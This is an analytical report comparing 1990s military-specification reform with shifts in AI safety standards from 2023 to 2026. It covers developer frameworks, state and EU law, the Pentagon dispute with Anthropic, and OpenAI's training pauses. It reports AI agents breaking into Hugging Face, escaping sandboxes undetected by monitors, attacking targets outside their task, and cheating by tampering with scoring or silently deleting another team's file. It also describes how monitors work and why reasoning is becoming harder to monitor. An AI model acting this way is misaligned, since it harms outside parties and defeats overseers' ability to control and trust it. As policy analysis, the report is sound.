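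Supporters of deregulation often cite one 1990s program, JDAM, while critics cite another, SBIRS-High. Differences between the programs partly reconcile the two cases. JDAM was a simple, disposable product that the military bought in bulk, and government staff worked closely with its contractors. SBIRS-High consisted of a few complicated satellites that had to last for years, and its government manager did not know what the contractor was doing.

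Some of the weapons the Pentagon wanted in 2025 resemble JDAM. In July Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumable items, which they can buy in bulk and replace when a better model appears. If a batch proves unreliable, the army can find out within months and switch suppliers. The case for lighter rules is much weaker for satellites, submarines and aircraft, which the military buys in small numbers and keeps for decades.

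At the usual pace of development, a major weapon begun under the 2025 rules would not reach operational tests until sometime between 2035 and 2040, though the reformers hope to make development much faster. The Pentagon has again changed its buying rules and cut its testing staff at the same time, so the effects of the two changes will be as hard to separate as they were after the 1990s reforms.

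## How AI behavioural standards have tightened and loosened, 2023 to 2026

AI standards have loosened and tightened at the same time. Two leading developers have weakened their promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous, and both referred to competitors when they did so. The Pentagon has used its power as a buyer to try to remove limits that one of its suppliers wanted to keep. But California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and in 2026 OpenAI twice paused training and tightened its internal rules after security incidents.

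### Who sets the standards and which are binding

Developers write many of the rules themselves. Some documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, describe how a model should act, for instance when a user's request conflicts with the instructions of the business that deployed it. Others, usually called safety frameworks, describe what the company must do as its models become more capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include a list of capabilities that would require new safeguards, protection against theft of the model, and conditions for halting its release or development.

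These documents are voluntary. Anthropic (2026) uses that word for its own framework, and a developer can rewrite its framework when it wants to.

Technical standards bodies write a second set of rules. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Like ISO 9000, it specifies how an organisation should manage its work but doesn't set a level of performance for the product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. It is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Two European committees, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to accompany the European Union's AI Act. Those will also be voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following an officially accepted standard has met the legal duty it covers.

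The main laws, the AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, bind everyone they cover. Contract terms bind only the buyer and the seller, as milspecs did, but a large enough buyer can use them to change what a supplier offers.

California's law also makes some of the voluntary rules enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework. The developer still decides most of what the framework contains and can change it later if it publishes a justification. MIL-Q-9858A, the old military quality standard, similarly let each contractor write the procedures it had to follow. Both arrangements give a company that expects enforcement a reason to promise less.

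### The main changes

| Date | Change | Direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic promises not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Tighter | Catastrophic risk |
| Oct 2023 | President Biden requires developers to report safety tests of the largest models | Tighter | Safety and national security |
| Jan 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser | Barriers to innovation |
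| Apr 2025 | OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | Looser | Rivals' conduct |
| Sept 2025 | California enacts its law on advanced models | Tighter | Catastrophic risk |
| Nov 2025 | The European Commission proposes postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties | Looser | Technical standards not ready |
| Dec 2025 | New York enacts its own law | Tighter | Catastrophic risk |
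| Jan 2026 | The Pentagon orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | Looser | Military speed and freedom of action |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Looser | Competition and weak regulation |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and wider monitoring | Tighter | A break-in by its own AI agents, and a more capable model |
| Sept 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord on audits and internal controls | Tighter, but not binding | Safety |
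| Sept–Oct 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation again | Tighter | A model gained internet access |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI describes reviews at each stage before release | Tighter | Risks before and after release |

The loosening came mostly from developers and the federal government, and the tightening from states and from OpenAI's response to its own incidents. Counting the changes is a poor way to judge the balance between them, because a promise that no one has yet had to keep may matter less than a rule that already governs every training run.

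### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A reader could reasonably conclude that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind, even if its rivals kept going.

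The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

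The same version introduced an exception under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would not do this lightly and would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) attributed the change to growing pressure to release models quickly, and noted that critics had already accused the company of lowering its standards for that reason. A week earlier, twelve former employees had argued in a court filing that OpenAI's planned corporate restructuring would encourage it to cut even more corners.

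Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the new version dropped the commitment to pause and turned some demanding safeguards, including a high level of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a published list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also includes procedures for outside reviewers to examine the risk reports.

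Anthropic publicly attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, in a statement quoted by Firstpost. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports the policy's fuller argument that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

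The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little to slow the others. But it holds only if the developer really is more careful than its rivals, and every developer has a commercial interest in believing that it is. A company could also use the argument to justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as someone else was behaving worse.

Two other events might have affected the timing or final wording of the change, though probably neither started it. California's law had taken effect eight weeks earlier, which made it riskier to publish a strict promise, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's restrictions on military use. But the person who led the rewrite said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before California passed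 its law or the Pentagon issued its new contract rules.

In the same post, the author disputes that Anthropic ever bound itself completely. Earlier versions of the policy included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the author concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was fully bound, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no developer's promises.

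GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", but it notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The immediate effect was therefore small. The constraint Anthropic gave up would have mattered most later, if its models had become dangerous faster than it could make them safe. By July 2026 the policy had been revised to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the same structure and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

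Commitments that depend on what competitors do can also make a company stricter. According to GovAI, Anthropic now promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, would let it relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

### State, federal and European law

The federal government began to set mandatory rules in October 2023, when Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, the next president could revoke it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, he issued a new order that described such policies as barriers to American leadership in AI.

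Since then, federal policy on the most advanced models has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary regime for these models.

The states moved the other way. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027. Both laws were weaker than some of their supporters had wanted.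 In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that a patchwork of state rules would burden the industry.

The new laws have already changed what developers write. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its safety practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

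A company can publish such a document without changing how it works. OpenAI could have done much of this mapping by describing its existing practices. The laws probably matter more as a minimum requirement, since a developer can no longer legally abandon its framework altogether.

The main change in Europe has been a proposal to delay the AI Act's heaviest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The proposal left in place the core duties of companies that make general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

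The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards. CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadlines, and companies would have had to comply with broad legal duties without detailed guidance. There is good evidence that cost mattered too, because the Commission put the delay in a larger package meant to make the EU's digital rules cheaper to follow. The two reasons are compatible, since companies usually spend more on compliance when they have to guess what a law requires.

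In the 1990s the Pentagon cancelled many military specifications before private committees had finished writing replacements. The Commission faced a similar shortage of finished standards and wanted to postpone the duties until the standards were ready. Postponement avoids imposing requirements that nobody knows how to meet, but it also gives companies that dislike the requirements a reason to let the standards committees work slowly.

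### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

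OpenAI gave two reasons. One was the break-in, after which it had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. The other was that Astra, a model it was developing, might be its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

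The 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI would have had to do some of this work even without the break-in. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. But the break-in probably explains why OpenAI acted so quickly and widely. Its earlier monitoring had focused on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

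Under the new rules, automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. These look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI also required stronger barriers between the internet and any system running code that a model has written. The measures use substantial computing power, and OpenAI said that the work had delayed its research.

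This monitoring has limits because the investigators rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

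According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed. If the newspaper was right, the company was adding written rules while breaking up a group of specialists who knew how to apply them. The Pentagon's reliability record suggests this would be a mistake, since its programmes did poorly when they had written plans but too few engineers.

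OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a second time from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument backed by evidence, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that AI developers could not yet make their arguments as rigorous as those companies do.

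By November OpenAI had turned some of this into procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use, and public release, and a model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

Nearly all the details of both pauses come from OpenAI, which also decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. It could change these rules as easily as it wrote them. The pauses are still the clearest case in this period of a developer making a large, immediate sacrifice for safety, and two incidents in OpenAI's own systems prompted them.

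OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind its rivals as well. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a proposed series of capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI said that pausing had hurt its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February when it gave up its promise to pause, but OpenAI's account of the disadvantage carries more weight because it had already paused. OpenAI's proposal did not settle where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the safety check.

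### The White House accord

In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point agreement with the White House on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would continue to let the largest developers regulate themselves. In practice, "morally binding" means that the government cannot fine a company for ignoring the agreement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the agreement "nonbinding".

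On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls into effect |
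| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The controls are supposed to monitor a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, which probably influenced it, although the White House did not give the incident as the reason.

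The deadlines should make it easy to see whether the companies have kept their promises, which improves on a general statement of principles. But outsiders will mostly be able to check whether an auditor and a set of controls exist. The announced milestones do not specify what an auditor must test, what result would count as a failure, or what a company must do after one. The companies also had only four weeks to hire an auditor, which is little time to find one skilled enough to examine an advanced model. The board review commitment is the weakest of the four because the companies promised only to "aim" for it.

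A voluntary agreement can still become binding. If all six companies adopt similar controls, a legislature could require those controls at little extra cost to anyone, and a customer could write them into a contract.

### The Pentagon as a buyer of AI

The Pentagon would be an obvious customer to do this, but its 2026 contract policy has focused on removing restrictions. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract within 180 days, or by early July, and to use models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications.

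According to Defense One (2026), this meant a military use of AI would no longer have to meet a higher standard specific to AI, only the ordinary legal rules on force, which apply whether or not AI is involved.

Hegseth's stated reason was speed. The strategy says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials must make new models available to troops within 30 days of their public release and remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. This makes it easier for managers to obtain waivers to drop requirements, whereas in 1994 Perry made managers obtain waivers to add military standards.

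Trump reinforced the policy in a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the memorandum requires contract clauses preventing companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing AI systems that the military or intelligence agencies depend on. It also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policy. Crowell & Moring expects these principles to become contract requirements.

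The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it gave agencies 120 days to develop standard methods of testing it. It forbids agencies to use AI for unauthorised surveillance or to censor free speech. These requirements are closer to performance specifications than to the old detailed milspecs. Their effect will depend on how demanding the tests are, and the January strategy gives officials strong reasons to keep the tests short.

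#### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic rejected these terms and refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Months of negotiation failed. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the move unprecedented.

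Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. A supplier that can decide how its product may be used has some control over the armed forces, and commanders have good reason to worry that a system might refuse an order during an operation.

Anthropic denied that its position was ideological. It said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety, and said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Better testing could help resolve the objection about reliability, which is partly about engineering, but the objection to surveillance would remain even if the models worked perfectly.

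The courts have disagreed about the government's motives. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of the laws. She called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also halted two wider measures, a ban on Anthropic that Trump had applied across the federal government and an order from Hegseth that forbade military contractors to deal with the company at all. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

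On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat the refusal as a risk, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

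The roles of buyer and supplier are reversed from the milspec debate. Before 1994 the Pentagon usually wanted stricter rules than its contractors would have chosen, and the contractors could comply or stop bidding. Here the supplier wanted the stricter rule, and the buyer punished it for insisting.

In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but within days it accepted the loss of a major customer to keep its two limits on military use. One plausible explanation is that a pause could have set it back in every market at once, while the limits mainly put its government business at risk. The Pentagon's designation was an attempt to increase that risk, because Hegseth's order to contractors would also have cut Anthropic off from a large part of American industry.

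## Which of the pressures on military specifications also act on AI standards

Six pressures strongly influenced which milspecs the Pentagon dropped and which it later wanted back: the visible cost of a standard, the Pentagon's share of the market, how long failures took to appear, who bore the losses from them, the supply of staff who could judge compliance, and the exemption of the most dangerous uses. All six have counterparts in AI, but some are much weaker there, and the exemption partly works in reverse.

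### The price of a safeguard

In 1994 Coopers & Lybrand estimated that the Pentagon's rules added 18 percent to prices. The firm did not estimate the value of the rules' benefits, so the rules looked more wasteful than they were.

AI developers have published a few figures of the same kind. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, in this case for help with weapons such as nerve agents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the screening increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 percent and made it refuse another 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a more efficient design, in which a light check screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computing. Anthropic put the extra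 computing for this design at about 1 percent and the refusals at 0.05 percent.

These figures cover one safeguard at one company and exclude the salaries of the people who built it. Still, the cost fell by more than 90% in about a year, whereas milspecs tended to become stricter and more expensive with each revision.

Delays, by contrast, have grown. OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced training in 2026 because of security problems. Testers have lost time too. During a hacking evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, AI agents took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI reported the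 incident in August and could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October. Better engineering can make a classifier cheaper, but a more capable model needs stronger containment, so delays may well keep growing.

Researchers can now measure part of what safeguards achieve. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in an earlier model generation and several hours in a later one. This is roughly a 40-fold improvement, though the testers still found a way past every system.

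Nobody can compare hours of work or an attacker's expenses with a computing bill without knowing how many people tried to misuse a model, gave up because of the safeguard, and would otherwise have succeeded. That number is unknown, so an executive who wants to cut safeguards, like Perry, still has the better data.

### No customer large enough to set the terms

The Pentagon lost its influence over chip makers as its share of integrated circuit sales fell from 100 percent in 1962 to less than 1 percent in 1997.

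The US Defense Department never had as large a share of the market for general AI models as it once had of the market for chips. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, and by that August the company's sales had reached an annual rate of over $5 billion. The agreement could therefore have provided up to $100 million a year, or about 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which is roughly the level at which chip makers had begun to find military orders more trouble than they were worth.

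The Pentagon did far more damage to Anthropic than you would expect from this share, because it could also use its power over thousands of other contractors. That power doesn't depend on how much AI the Pentagon buys, though the ruling against Hegseth's order to contractors showed that it has legal limits.

A banking regulator can make the same demand of every bank, and AI developers would then face that demand from all of them at once. Civil aviation maintains its software standard this way. But aircraft software has only one use, while a general model serves banks, schools and teenagers. A developer can satisfy the banks with a special setting or a separate contract and leave the product unchanged for other users. Industry rules are therefore more likely to produce a stricter version for that industry than a stricter model for everyone.

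Having many buyers also gives AI standards some protection, because no single customer can abolish a standard for everyone by deciding that it costs too much. Perry could change the rules for most of the defence market with one memorandum because his department was the dominant customer.

### Failures that testers can see

Most new weapons took ten years or more to reach the operational tests that showed how often they broke down, whereas an AI model can go through hundreds of tests within days of its release.

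In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One part of it measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks by tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

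| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top could easily change, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

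The newer Anthropic and Google models in this table also cheated less than their older ones, though the Google models may not be close equivalents. No law set a maximum rate of cheating. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce this kind of cheating, since customers will notice if an agent deletes a colleague's files. A standard against it requires something many buyers already want, which makes it much easier to sustain than the Orange Book's highest security levels were.

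A model that does well on one behaviour may do badly on another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models for buyers, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives guessing rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate, and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its earlier article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

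A low guessing rate doesn't make a model useful either. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on a September board in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. It presumably declined to answer most of the questions it didn't know, of which there would have been a great many. A contract that set only a maximum guessing rate would favour such a model over a far more knowledgeable one.

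### Whether buyers reward good behaviour

Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have measurably affected sales. The firm's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that customers want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default", but he sells evaluations to AI developers, so he has an interest in this being true.

Artificial Analysis's rankings roughly indicate what it thinks buyers care about. Its main index combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5 percent of the weight to not guessing when a model doesn't know the answer, and none of the nine tests is specifically about cheating or resistance to misuse. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place despite its guessing rate. If the index scores this part simply as the share of questions a model doesn't know the answer to on which it does not guess, GPT-6.2 Astra would have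 gained just under 3 points by guessing as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon, which is more than half of the 5 points by which it improved on its predecessor. The incentive to guess less is therefore real but modest.

Cost gets more attention. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its highest setting, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored only about 3 points lower. A company choosing between them can see the eightfold price difference immediately, but it has to look elsewhere to find out which model is more likely to deceive employees, and then decide how far to trust what it finds.

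Much of the available safety information still comes from developers, and they can revise it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores after launch and kept changing others. Corrections can be legitimate, but a buyer who decided on launch day would have used numbers that have since changed.

### Failures that are getting harder to see

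Some failures are becoming less visible. Monitors like OpenAI's rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this opportunity for monitoring fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

By December 2026, several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model had declined in AISI's pre-release tests, according to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some had declined faster than they expected.

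According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. When a model can do this much work without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all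 the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

An inspector can check a log to see whether an agent asked for permission before deleting data, but checking whether a model planned to deceive its users requires evidence about its reasoning, and that evidence is getting scarcer. Developers could preserve it by training models to reason in readable text. If models that reason silently prove faster or more capable, though, readable reasoning will become another requirement that puts developers who comply at a disadvantage to competitors who skip it.

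### Tests that disagree with one another

Engineers had decades of experience with milspec tests for heat and vibration, and the physics was the same from one radio to the next. Tests for AI behaviour are a few years old, and their results depend heavily on who runs them.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) collects several estimates of how often models cheat on one set of hacking exercises. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs, and a study called Meerkat had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models through 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successes. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. The gap arose mostly because some models looked up published solutions or read the answer files.

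NIST's percentage is a share of all its logs, including failures, while the other two are shares of successes only. Calculated NIST's way, Dreadnode's result would be about 15 percent (37.1 percent of 41.5 percent), still some fifty times NIST's. Differences in the models, their internet access and the definition of cheating may explain the remaining gap.

Instructions reduced cheating, but not reliably. When Dreadnode added an explicit list of prohibited behaviour and a threat of failure, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33 to 8.5 percent. Yet four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and others switched from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A standard that required only such an instruction would produce a document to show an inspector but leave some of the cheating in place.

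Results for related models can also differ. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks so that it could see what the model would attempt. Two months later, the model's successor had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the two tests may measure different behaviors. Rankings also vary among Gray Swan's own tests. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files.

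Even a careful count will miss cases. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the totals as lower bounds.

If a regulator writes today's test into a binding AI standard, the test may measure little of interest in two years, much as military specifications for electronics fell behind commercial chips. But if the standard doesn't specify a test, developers can choose their own.

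### Harm that other people pay for

Programme managers who cut reliability testing saved money from their own budgets and left somebody else to pay for repairs years later.

AI developers can also pass on harm, often to people who have never used their products. Hugging Face did not ask OpenAI to test hacking agents against it, and the people whom AISI's agents targeted had no part in the evaluation. But both incidents came to light within weeks, and the organisations responsible stopped work and tightened their controls. Weapon programmes rarely got such quick feedback. Embarrassment may have contributed to these responses, since both organisations say publicly that they take safety seriously.

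Misuse is a harder problem because an attacker can pick the model with the weakest safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. By its estimate, the strongest safeguards cost more than a hundred times as much to defeat as the weakest. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards therefore protects its own reputation but may do little for the public while an equally capable rival stays easy to exploit. This gives careful developers a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, and a reason to spend less on safeguards if they can't get one.

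A harm that takes longer to appear may be impossible to trace. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A victim who wants compensation has to show what the system did and who could have prevented it. A developer that expects never to face such a claim has less reason to pay for prevention.

The damage may also be permanent. The Air Force could pay to redesign a broken fin on a guided bomb. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. The four models on Gray Swan's list with published weights cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs. A biological attack would be far worse, and no later correction would undo it. The closest military parallel is SBIRS-High, whose satellites nobody could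 repair after launch. Standards that rely on learning from failure, as reliability growth does, are a poor fit for failures that must not happen even once.

### People who can judge compliance

Weapon reliability suffered after the 1990s partly because the Pentagon lost its specialists, including nine-tenths of the reliability engineers at one buying centre.

In this respect the trend for AI is better than it was for weapons. Governments had almost no such specialists in AI to lose. Britain founded AISI in November 2023, and AISI now calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. It tests leading models before their release and has published results unwelcome to their developers. METR, FAR.AI and Gray Swan add expertise outside government.

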